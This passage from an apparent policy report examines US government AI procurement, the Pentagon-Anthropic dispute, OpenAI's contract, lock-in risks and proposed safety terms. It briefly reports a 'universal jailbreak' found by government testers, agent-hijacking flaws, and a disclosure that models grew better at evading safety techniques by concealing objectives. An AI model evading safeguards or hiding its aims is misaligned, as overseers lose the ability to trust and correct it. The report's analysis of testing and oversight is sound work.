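One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours' work on government systems. The official blamed the difference on GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the remark is weak evidence of whether Claude was better than its replacements.

The Pentagon has not published what the move cost. Its own spending would understate the total, because contractors that had built Claude into their products had to change them too. Technology trade associations told the California court that the orders had ended contracts, disrupted work and forced companies to re-engineer what they sold to the military. The Pentagon's budget did not directly cover these costs, which may have made the decision to leave easier.

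Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its view of Anthropic. The Pentagon's unclassified portal already offered Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

### What civilian agencies did

Civilian agencies turned Claude off much faster. On the day of Trump's order, GSA removed Anthropic's models from its USAi platform and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury removed it within a week. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and Homeland Security told its technicians to block Claude with a firewall.

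The California court does not list what these agencies used instead. The best-documented case is still HHS, which moved staff to its other approved tools. On 2 March, three days after the order to stop, HHS had told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency with an exit plan would have done beforehand.

The speed of the shutdown shows that agencies could do without Claude for a while, but not that they could replace it well. Judge Lin suspended the orders after 27 days, before most agencies would have had time to rebuild anything complicated. No agency has published what the shutdown cost.

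The promotional deals may have made Claude easier to drop, since an agency's staff might have had another cheap chatbot they could use right away. In that respect, the deals gave agencies some protection against dependence on any one vendor, at least for simple tasks.

### Why Anthropic got another OneGov deal

Trump's order said the government would not do business with Anthropic again. GSA announced its new deal with the company exactly eight months later.

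The court rulings made this possible. Lin's March order restored the situation that existed before the dispute, and in August she found that GSA and seven other civilian agencies or departments had acted unlawfully when they cut Anthropic off. The appeals court's September decision applied only to the Pentagon. GSA was therefore free to deal with Anthropic, though neither court required it to buy anything.

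Parts of the government clearly wanted to work with Anthropic. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House staff. News reports at the time said NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one branch of the department was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was removing Claude. In October FedScoop described Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently "solid".

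The government as a whole therefore never left Anthropic for long. The Pentagon moved its own systems to other models, but civilian agencies returned after a few weeks.

### The contract with OpenAI

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's designation of Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted it was "rushed".

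OpenAI accepted "any lawful use", and the published terms on autonomous weapons and surveillance refer to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Tillipman argues that the main difference from Anthropic's position is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. Under OpenAI's terms, the government decides what the law allows, and a contractor that disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling.

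OpenAI added stronger wording on 2 March, after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. The new text bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" leaves a large gap. If an analyst investigated a foreign suspect and the model also produced a profile of the suspect's American relatives, the Pentagon might say it had not intended to monitor them. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

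OpenAI may have more control in practice than the contract implies. It said in March that it would run its models only in the cloud and keep control of access and monitoring. It could also update its classifiers, programs that check how people use a model and can block a request. If a classifier blocked a use that the contract permitted, the military would get no answer until OpenAI changed the classifier or the Pentagon used another model. Tillipman says this may be the "most meaningful protection available" because it can stop a use before it happens.

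She also doubts that the protection would survive a serious disagreement. Hegseth's January memo told the department to use models free of vendor policies that might limit lawful military applications, and OpenAI's technical safeguards could count as such limits. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to accept them "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

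By this account, OpenAI had more day-to-day control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. That weakens the argument that Anthropic was dangerous because it might interfere with an operation. The Pentagon could reply that OpenAI had agreed to defer to it on lawful use and Anthropic had not. Without the full contract, we cannot know whether OpenAI could lawfully block a request that the Pentagon considered legal, or whether the same controls apply to ChatGPT in Maven.

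Running a model in the vendor's cloud has mixed effects on safety. The vendor can fix a fault for every user at once and watch for misuse. But it can also replace or withdraw the model, which Anthropic could not do to the copies it had already delivered. A government that wants to keep running a tested version needs either its own copy or a contractual right to continued access to that version.

### How far does the case generalise?

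The dispute showed that a vendor that cares enough about a term can refuse even its most powerful customer. The Pentagon made a credible threat to leave and carried it out. Its leaders evidently valued unrestricted use more than they feared switching vendors. Anthropic still didn't change its mind, even though it later estimated that the full set of restrictions on it could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It held that giving up its two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded.

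Anthropic's competitors gave the Pentagon what it wanted. An agency that wanted an audit could also turn to other vendors, but only if at least one suitable vendor would agree to be audited.

The government used its power to loosen a vendor's restrictions. People who think elected officials should set the limits on military AI may see this as proper, and a different administration could use the same methods to demand more testing. For now, though, the case may discourage companies from setting their own safety limits. The trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

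A civilian agency would have much less power than the Pentagon. Other agency heads can use the law that the appeals court considered, but they must first find in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security. A benefits office whose chatbot vendor had refused an audit would struggle to show that. It also could not count on the same deference from judges. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it stressed that the country was in "an active military conflict".

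The agency would also have less reason than the Pentagon to accept the disruption. The Pentagon was fighting over who controls its weapons, and it had the president's support. An official who wanted to read a vendor's incident reports would have to persuade colleagues to give up a tool they liked and then find the money to replace it.

But an audit is a much smaller demand than the one the Pentagon made of Anthropic. Anthropic let the military test every new model and fixed the CDC's problem without being threatened, so an ordinary request for an audit might succeed even though Hegseth's ultimatum failed.

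## How much safety leverage does a government have as a customer?

Government customers probably provide about 1% of Anthropic's revenue, and they may provide an even smaller share of OpenAI's. The money agencies spend on AI has never given them much leverage, so they have little of it to lose by becoming dependent on a vendor. But a government can offer a vendor more than money, and it has other ways to get a model tested.

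### Government's share of revenue

The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to tell a court what the Pentagon's supply-chain designation would cost it. In March 2026 its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said the company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers that year, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes. That is $67.2 billion a year, so the government's share is roughly:

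$0.5 billion ÷ $67.2 billion = 0.7%

The projection is older than the revenue figure, and Anthropic has since lost its Pentagon work. As a check, Anthropic's estimate of the government's savings from its October discount implies sales of about $1.5 billion over 27 months, or $0.67 billion a year, which is 1.0% of the same total.

OpenAI has not published a comparable figure. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. Civilian spending could grow to roughly $2.3 billion a year if 3.5 million federal employees used AI at the same rate as the heavy user in the earlier example, which would spend $6.6 million a year on 10,000 staff.

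| Estimate | Government revenue per year | Company revenue per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from its March projection | $0.5bn | $67.2bn | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, from its October discount | $0.67bn | $67.2bn | 1.0% |
| OpenAI, if the Pentagon spent the full $200m in one year | $0.2bn | $50bn | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, if every federal employee were a heavy user | $2.3bn | $50bn | 4.6% |

These estimates may miss government purchases made through contractors. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Even so, some private customers account for far more revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, an average of 5% each.

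Agencies paying promotional prices could withhold almost no revenue from vendors. They had placed a little over 120 orders for OneGov's AI products by May 2026. At a dollar or less each, those orders would have earned the vendors about $120 in total, apart from any paid upgrades.

### What could 1% of revenue buy?

Even a small share of a very large company's revenue can pay for a lot of testing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 11% in the third quarter. At that margin, $500 million in annual government sales would bring in $55 million in profit. Losing the government would probably cost Anthropic more than that, because it would still have to pay for most of its research. A vendor should therefore be willing to spend $1 million on extra tests to keep the whole government as a customer.

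Delaying a model is much more expensive. Anthropic earns about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 5%, a hypothetical figure, each week's delay would cost the company $65 million in sales. An eight-week delay would cost as much as the public sector was expected to spend in a year. A government that relied only on its spending could probably get a vendor to accept an audit, but would struggle to make it delay a release.

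### What else does a government customer offer?

Future sales are worth more to a vendor than current ones. Ramasamy told the court that Anthropic expected its public-sector business to grow to multiple billions of dollars within five years. Insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the long-term loss from the Pentagon's designation at tens of billions, including indirect contracts. Ramasamy's figure is more reliable, since he gave it to a court and the insiders were anonymous. OpenAI may care about future government sales even more, since its revenue barely grew in October and November, according to Landymore. 정 (2026) reports in *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로* that OpenAI has also offered its federal discount to state and local governments and estimates that the deal could reach 23 million public-sector workers.

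The government's opinion of a vendor can also affect private sales. The Standard reported that after the designation, one financial technology company halved a $10 million contract with Anthropic, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Four days before Anthropic sued, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of customers. A rule can still frighten customers it doesn't apply to. But the executives who described the damage to the court had a reason to stress it, since they were asking a judge to stop it.

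Anthropic grew quickly anyway. Quartz reported that the number of clients spending at least $1 million a year had more than doubled since February, to over 1,000, and Fried reported nearly 2,000 by October. Some consumers rewarded Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, and Claude downloads rose 51% over the weekend when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The lasting damage might have been worse if the California court had not suspended the government's orders in March. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic still warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

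The designation was frightening because it also threatened Anthropic's sales to military contractors. Its finance chief said Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from companies that depended on the Pentagon. A benefits office that cancelled its chatbot would not worry the vendor's other customers, such as banks, in the same way.

An agency can also offer a vendor its security approval, which is valuable because other buyers may copy it, as other agencies did with the Justice Department's approval of GCC High. The agency loses some of this leverage once it grants the approval.

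Classified work can also give a vendor a head start on its rivals, though Anthropic's did not last long. Tillipman notes that Anthropic was the first leading AI developer on the government's classified networks. In March, insiders cited by Axios thought competing models might need months to come close to Claude in warfare. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

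### Has a public buyer ever changed a product for everyone?

In the clearest software example in this history, Microsoft expanded free security logs for private customers as well as agencies, though government purchasing power was only part of the reason.

Car airbags show how a government purchase and a law can work together. In the mid-1980s the US General Services Administration ordered about 5,000 Ford cars with driver's airbags, when few American cars had them. The order gave Ford a guaranteed buyer and a chance to show that the technology worked. But airbags became universal because regulators and then Congress required them.

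Eyre suggests that contract terms may also spread between competitors. If bidders must accept a condition to win government work, other firms may adopt it so that they can bid next time. American presidents have used contracts for much broader aims than buying goods cheaply. In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt required defence contractors not to discriminate by race, and in 2015 Barack Obama required federal contractors to give their workers paid sick leave. This power has legal limits, and appeals courts disagreed over whether Joe Biden could use the same purchasing law as Obama to make contractors vaccinate their staff.

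There is no well-documented case of an AI developer changing a model for all its customers because a government agency threatened to stop buying it. Anthropic's work with the CDC on refused prompts came close, but the agency asked for help and does not seem to have made such a threat. The best examples of governments improving AI products come from testing agreements.

### Voluntary testing agreements

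The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for national security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give its predecessor access to major models before and after release. Both companies also work with the UK AI Security Institute.

These agreements have given governments much better access than the GSA AI clause. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and found two new security flaws. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and had access to versions of the models without their usual safeguards. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

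Both institutes also tested the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. They found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets around a model's safeguards on many different questions. Anthropic said the discovery led it to restructure its defences. These changes protected every customer, including those outside government.

Testing expanded in 2026. In April the UK institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. In May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

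No government had to threaten to switch vendors to get these agreements. The companies got free work from skilled testers, some of whom had access to classified knowledge about weapons or hacking, and evidence they could show regulators and customers. Because the companies benefited, the agreements are weak evidence that governments have leverage. A company that wants the tests may still stop cooperating when one threatens to delay an important release.

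### Laws, lawsuits and emergency powers

Purchasing is one of four main ways governments can make safety demands without relying on a vendor's goodwill. It most clearly depends on the government being able to leave the vendor, while the other three depend on this to varying degrees.

| Route | Does it depend on being able to switch? | What it produced in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Usually, unless the contract already contains the right | Rights to test finished products and to receive notice of weaker guardrails |
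| Legislation | Not for fines or disclosure, but a ban would | Published safety plans, duties to report incidents, and warnings to investors |
| Litigation | No | Contract documents and company sales figures |
| Emergency powers | Only if the government excludes the vendor | An export control on Anthropic, and a threat to compel it to supply Claude |

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The reporting rule covers incidents unrelated to any government contract, but it does not let state officials test models. The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models itself, with enforcement powers due to begin in August 2026.

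Even laws that aren't about AI can make vendors disclose useful information. To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to tell investors about its risks. According to Nolan, it warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms, Fried reports. An agency with the GSA AI clause in its contract would have no clear right to demand either fact.

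Lawsuits have mostly revealed documents. A freedom-of-information suit by the news organisation The Intercept showed that the Pentagon wanted an AI tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Anthropic's own lawsuit made public what the company expected to earn from the government. Lawsuits don't depend on a customer's willingness to leave, but they are slow, and a court can usually enforce only duties that already exist.

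Emergency powers are faster. In June 2026 the government imposed an export control on Anthropic, and the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against it, according to Fortune. The government did not have to be Anthropic's customer to do this. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use in February, could be even more useful to a government that depends on a vendor, because it can force a company to keep supplying a product. President Biden used the same law in a 2023 order that required developers to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a safety demand made this way may last only while the president who made it is in office.

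The GSA AI clause doesn't require pre-release testing, which is one of its biggest gaps. As of early June, Trump had still not issued an AI order that might have required companies to share new models with regulators before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The White House later promised to review closed models, but that promise is weaker than a legal right to see them.

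### Could dependence weaken regulation too?

Agencies that use a chatbot could weaken a safety law, even if the law does not depend on the government's ability to switch vendors. The agencies, unlike the regulator, would have to replace the chatbot if it were suspended. Suppose a regulator wants the power to suspend a model after a serious incident. A benefits agency that uses the model to process claims might warn that a suspension would delay payments. The regulator could then exempt government systems, allow a long grace period or drop the power.

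The Justice Department's support for Microsoft in the GCC High review shows that an agency can lobby another part of government on behalf of its vendor. For AI, this is still conjecture, as there is no public record of an agency opposing an AI safety law because it relied on a particular model. But such objections could easily stay private, since agencies often comment on one another's proposals before they are published.

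Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that dependence has gone this far. The government imposed an export control on Anthropic two months after news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency were using its Mythos model. The Pentagon had also acted against Anthropic while the military relied on Claude. But senior officials supported both actions, and a junior regulator trying to enforce a technical safety rule might give way much sooner.

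Dependence could also make a government more interested in safety. An agency that trusts AI agents with tax records has good reason to want incident reports, and its staff will learn about faults that a regulator might miss. This will help only if agencies share what they learn and don't treat every fault as a threat to a tool they need.

As with GCC High, the risk seems greatest for powers that would take a product away, and smallest for a law that only requires a developer to publish its test results. Fines fall somewhere in between, since a vendor might pass the cost on to its customers.

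### Contracts or law?

One argument for using contracts is that an agency can ask a vendor for an audit now, without waiting for Congress. Eyre, writing about competition rather than safety, notes that contracting officers have broad discretion over technical requirements and face few restrictions on what they can ask for. GSA took about seven months to turn its first draft AI clause into a working policy. Contracts can also be more precise than laws, which is useful because a hospital and a tax office may need very different tests.

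Tillipman thinks contracts are a poor substitute for public law. They bind only the parties that sign them, so a vendor's other customers get no enforceable protection. They also lack the public debate and durability of a statute. OpenAI and the Pentagon tightened their contract within days of a public backlash, and they could later agree to loosen it just as quickly.

Tillipman also doubts that ending a contract is much of a safeguard, because it withdraws the whole product and cannot undo harm already done. Some Pentagon AI deals may fall outside the normal federal contracting rules. If so, any process for settling disputes depends on what the parties negotiated.

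The Pentagon has used its buying power to remove restrictions, which is another reason for caution. A safety law could set a minimum that neither the vendor nor the customer could negotiate away, though a legislature could also write a bad law.

Contracts seem most useful for demands that are easy for the vendor to meet and specific to the agency, such as tests on its own cases or a warning before a model changes. Law is better suited to demands that would put a vendor at a disadvantage if it met them alone. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept evaluators working inside it, but will take the other steps known as "Pacing the Frontier" only if the rest of the industry does too. A customer that provides 1% of one company's revenue cannot guarantee that the rest of the industry will.

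## Which rules and purchasing practices guard against lock-in?

Federal purchasing rules have long treated an unusually low offer as a warning sign. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, has a term for one form of this, "buying-in". Under *3.501-1 Definition* (2026), a company buys in when it offers a price below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss from the same customer, for example by raising the contract's price after the award or by winning follow-on contracts at "artificially high prices".

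### The buying-in rule

The rule does not ban buying-in, but under *3.501-2 General* (2026), contracting officers must stop a company from recovering its losses through contract changes or through follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis". They should also seek a price commitment for as much of the programme as is practical, through a multiyear contract or options priced at the start.

The mandatory part has little force against the AI deals. Agencies rarely do cost analysis, which examines a supplier's own costs and profit, for commercial products such as ChatGPT. They compare the price with the market instead. An official would also struggle to call OpenAI's renewal price artificially high when it is half the commercial rate. The rule covers only price, so a vendor could charge a fair amount at renewal and still refuse every audit.

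The advice about price commitments fits much better. In August 2025, GSA could have asked each vendor to name its second-year price before any agency signed up. Microsoft's Copilot offer came closest, since it included discounts for later years.

The government's rewrite of the FAR has so far kept the buying-in rule almost word for word in its interim text, *FAR Overhaul*. The law firm Wiley notes in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* that nearly all agencies have adopted the interim texts.

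The buying-in rule's long-term future is less certain. In June 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed permanent rules that go well beyond the interim ones. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* lists the main protections that would stay, including those against kickbacks and conflicts of interest, but does not mention buying-in. President Trump has ordered the council to keep only provisions that a statute requires or that are essential to sound purchasing. The buying-in rule cites no statute, so the council could drop it more easily than the ban on kickbacks.

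### Free services and the duty to compete

The Antideficiency Act, which stops agencies from spending money Congress has not given them, also bars them from accepting "voluntary services" except in emergencies. This ban mainly prevents suppliers from doing unrequested work and then demanding payment. Federal auditors have long accepted free services if the supplier agrees in writing beforehand never to ask for money, so the ban does little to prevent dependence on a supplier. Charging one dollar mostly avoids the ban anyway, because the agency is then buying the product.

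Federal law also normally requires agencies to hold a competition before they buy. But they can generally make purchases of less than about $15,000 without comparing offers, so a one-dollar order doesn't need a competition. The requirement takes effect when the price rises above that limit, after staff have spent a year getting used to one product. HHS, the health department, reached that point in October 2026 and announced that it would buy Claude without a competition.

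### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage, a small Virginia business that sells AI tools to government, tried to challenge the OpenAI and Anthropic deals as a cause of lock-in. On 15 August 2025, it filed protests with GAO, Congress's audit office, which also hears complaints about federal contracts.

Ask Sage argued that a one-dollar unlimited licence did not fit commercial practice, risked "an impermissible vendor lock-in scenario" and would hinder later competition. It also said that ChatGPT did not meet federal security requirements and Claude did not meet export-control rules for military technology. When GSA announced the Google deal a week later, Ask Sage quickly protested that too, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

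Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, also complained in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that the dollar bought only the user interface, and that agencies would have to pay regular fees for secure models. That seems overstated, because Carahsoft's guide included two lines of Claude models in the one-dollar price. His complaint about security had more substance, since ChatGPT did not reach FedRAMP's moderate level until the following April. Ask Sage also had an interest in making these complaints, as it was trying to sell a competing product.

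GAO dismissed both protests on 18 December without ruling on any of the allegations, as Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) reported. The ChatGPT decision, GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), explains that the product had been on Carahsoft's Schedule contract since June 2024 and GSA had created the one-dollar offer by changing the price list. GAO does not normally review changes to an existing contract.

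GAO makes an exception when a change goes beyond the contract's original scope, because the government may then have avoided a competition that the law required. But only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract can use that exception. Ask Sage sold its products through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier to the bidder. GAO dismissed the Claude protest for the same reasons in a second decision, also called *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025).

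As a result, small AI companies that sell through a reseller cannot bring this kind of protest, even though they may lose business to a rival charging one dollar. Carahsoft had little reason to complain, since it sells both companies' products. Nobody has yet obtained a ruling on whether a nominal price can unlawfully lock an agency in.

### The White House memo on buying AI

M-25-22, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, deals with lock-in more directly. It directs agencies to protect themselves through terms on data and model portability, clear pricing and licensing, and knowledge transfer from vendor to agency. Vendors may not train their commercial products on an agency's non-public data without the agency's express permission. Such training could give the existing vendor an advantage that no rival could match.

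The memo applied to new solicitations and contract renewals from autumn 2025. By then GSA had announced six of its seven AI deals.

There is little evidence of compliance with the memo. GSA says its OneGov agreements support it, but the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman found in her March 2026 paper that most of the renewal terms were not public, which seems inconsistent with clear pricing. GSA was more open about the 2026 renewals, publishing the discounts and end dates. It has also put data-export terms into its AI clause. There seems to be no public count of the AI contracts that include the portability terms or the agencies that have used them.

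Portability also helps much less with an AI agent than with a chat history. A benefits agency could export its agent's instructions, but another model might interpret "recent proof of income" differently and reject people the old one accepted.

An agency that switches vendors would benefit most from keeping its own test cases, which it could use to check any replacement. It can take the model itself only if the model is open, as Llama is, because closed vendors do not hand over their weights.

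### Binding and published prices

Tillipman proposes that agencies get binding prices in their contracts for the period after the promotion, limit pilots, and track their dependence. She also proposes that GSA admit vendors to OneGov only if they publish their terms for the full life of a deal. She argues that agencies need to secure exit rights before they adopt a tool, because those rights will be hard to get later.

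A binding price stops a vendor from charging an agency extra when leaving would be expensive. But a vendor with less to gain later will charge more at the start. In 2025, for example, a vendor might have asked for $5 a seat instead of $1 an agency, and fewer staff would have had access. A fixed price could also leave the agency overpaying if AI becomes cheaper, so a maximum price is safer.

The 2026 renewals only partly follow this advice, because they fix the discount and not the price. Even a fixed price per token would not stop an agency's costs from rising. If a new model uses three times as many tokens to process each application, the agent that cost $500,000 a year in the earlier estimate would cost $1.5 million. An agency could guard against this by capping the price of a completed task or by securing the right to stay on the older model.

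A vendor held to a low price can still refuse tests and audits, so agencies should settle the price and the safety terms together.

Publishing the terms would cost little and would let agencies compare offers before choosing. It could also let vendors watch each other's prices and stop undercutting one another. The FAR lists "follow-the-leader pricing" among the possible signs of collusion. In 2025, however, vendors undercut one another's published prices.

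### Small pilots and a record of dependence

A small pilot limits how much an agency would lose by leaving a vendor. At the earlier estimate of five hours per employee, moving a 500-person pilot would cost $150,000, compared with $3 million for all 10,000 staff. GSA's buying guide recommends starting with "a small user group" and measuring the results. GSA's per-agency prices discouraged this, because including the other 9,500 people added nothing to the price.

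The objection is that those 9,500 people might benefit from the tool. If it saves each of them an hour a week, five weeks of delay would lose as much time as switching would have taken. If the tool works that well, keeping it easy to switch doesn't justify limiting the agency to a pilot for a year. A better reason for a pilot is that the agency can learn what it needs to test, and get the right to run those tests into the contract, before it gives the tool to everyone. That might take two or three months.

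Dependency tracking means keeping a record of which tasks rely on which vendor, what staff have customised, and what they would use instead. The record doesn't itself make switching easier, but an agency can use it to see where its threat to leave is weak. HHS asked its staff to "understand dependencies" only after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

Better records have already helped with ordinary software. VA saved about $65 million by analysing one of its licences. Keeping these records takes staff time, and they soon go out of date if nobody is responsible for them. Employees may also resent detailed monitoring of how they work, though an agency could avoid much of that resentment by tracking tasks instead of individuals.

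### Rehearsed exits

British experience suggests that a written exit plan is not enough to prevent lock-in. Britain's standard government contract for complex services requires the supplier to write one, and the government's guidance on buying AI has warned against lock-in since 2020. The NHS had an exit plan for Palantir, but ministers concluded they could not replace the company in four months.

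Rehearsing a switch can reveal such problems while there is still time to act. For a chat tool, an agency might move 200 people to a rival product for a day and record what they could not do. Even if they got no work done, the lost time would cost about $96,000 at $60 an hour. The agency would learn how long a real move might take, and staff would get some practice with the alternative. Rehearsing the replacement of an AI agent costs more, because someone has to build and test the new one first.

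Staff who lose a tool they like during a rehearsal may turn to one the agency has not approved. A short rehearsal might also go smoothly because people put off their difficult work until the next day.

HHS had an unplanned test of working without Claude when it switched Claude off in March 2026, yet in October it still called Claude the only tool that could meet its needs. Either the alternatives had worked badly or HHS did not use what it had learned. It has not published an account of how the change went.

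### Two vendors in parallel

Having a second vendor makes a government's threat to leave the first credible only if staff keep using the second vendor's tool for the same work. An idle chat account now costs nothing, so the expense of a second vendor comes from a second security approval, extra training and, for an agent, maintaining a second version.

Splitting real cases between two agents could be unfair, because two people in the same circumstances might get different decisions. An agency could instead let one agent make all the decisions and run the other in the background on a tenth of the cases. If the second agent processed 100,000 applications a year at 200,000 tokens each, it would use about $50,000 of tokens at the assumed price of $2.50 per million. Seeing where the two agents disagree could also help the agency find faults in either.

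A second vendor gives an agency no extra leverage if both vendors refuse the same demand, and it helps little if both models have the same fault.

### A shared gateway

USAi, GSA's platform for trying out different companies' models, could keep staff from getting used to one vendor's product by offering all the models through a single portal. The government would also have its own usage records instead of relying on the vendors' records.

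GSA provided USAi free for its first year. Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that GSA began charging a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs" at the start of September 2026. GSA did not tell her how large the fee was. Agencies could still get ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini directly for a dollar or less that month, so USAi, the vendor-neutral option, may have become the most expensive. GSA has to pay for the platform somehow, but charging for it while the vendors' own products are nearly free encourages agencies to choose a single vendor.

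A gateway has other drawbacks. It may lack a vendor's newest features, especially for building agents, and an agent built around one model can be hard to switch to another even within a shared portal. Agencies also come to depend on whoever runs the gateway. On the day of Trump's order against Anthropic, GSA removed the company's models from USAi. GSA could use the same control for safety, by withdrawing a model that had failed a serious test from every agency on the platform at once, but whether that control is reassuring depends on who makes the decision and why.

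USAi has had too few users to show whether a gateway can preserve leverage across a large department. JPMorgan's portal works on a much larger scale, but a bank can require its staff to use one portal more easily than GSA can require it of other agencies.

### What to ask for before signing

An agency's best chance to get safety terms is before its staff start using a tool. The following specimen goes further than the GSA AI clause on each of the three safety demands:

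- Run our tests on your model. The vendor gives the agency at least 30 days to test a new model before any of its staff have to use it. If the model fails a test that both sides agreed on in advance, the agency can keep the old one for another 90 days at the same price.
- Let an auditor inspect your records. The vendor reports within 72 hours if one of its models gets around its safeguards or acts without permission, including during the vendor's own evaluations. An independent auditor can inspect the related logs and unpublished test results, and must protect trade secrets.
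- Change or withdraw this behaviour. When the agency reports a serious fault, the vendor has 14 days to fix it or return the agency to an earlier version without the fault. If it does neither, it pays the agency's switching costs up to a fixed sum, such as $3 million, instead of a share of the order's value.

The duty to report incidents would have covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which the GSA AI clause probably didn't cover. Vendors would resist some of the other terms, particularly keeping an old model running for one customer. A small customer has little chance of getting that term on its own, so GSA would have to ask for it on behalf of every agency. GSA's next good opportunity is the negotiation over what will replace Google's 47-cent price in February 2027.
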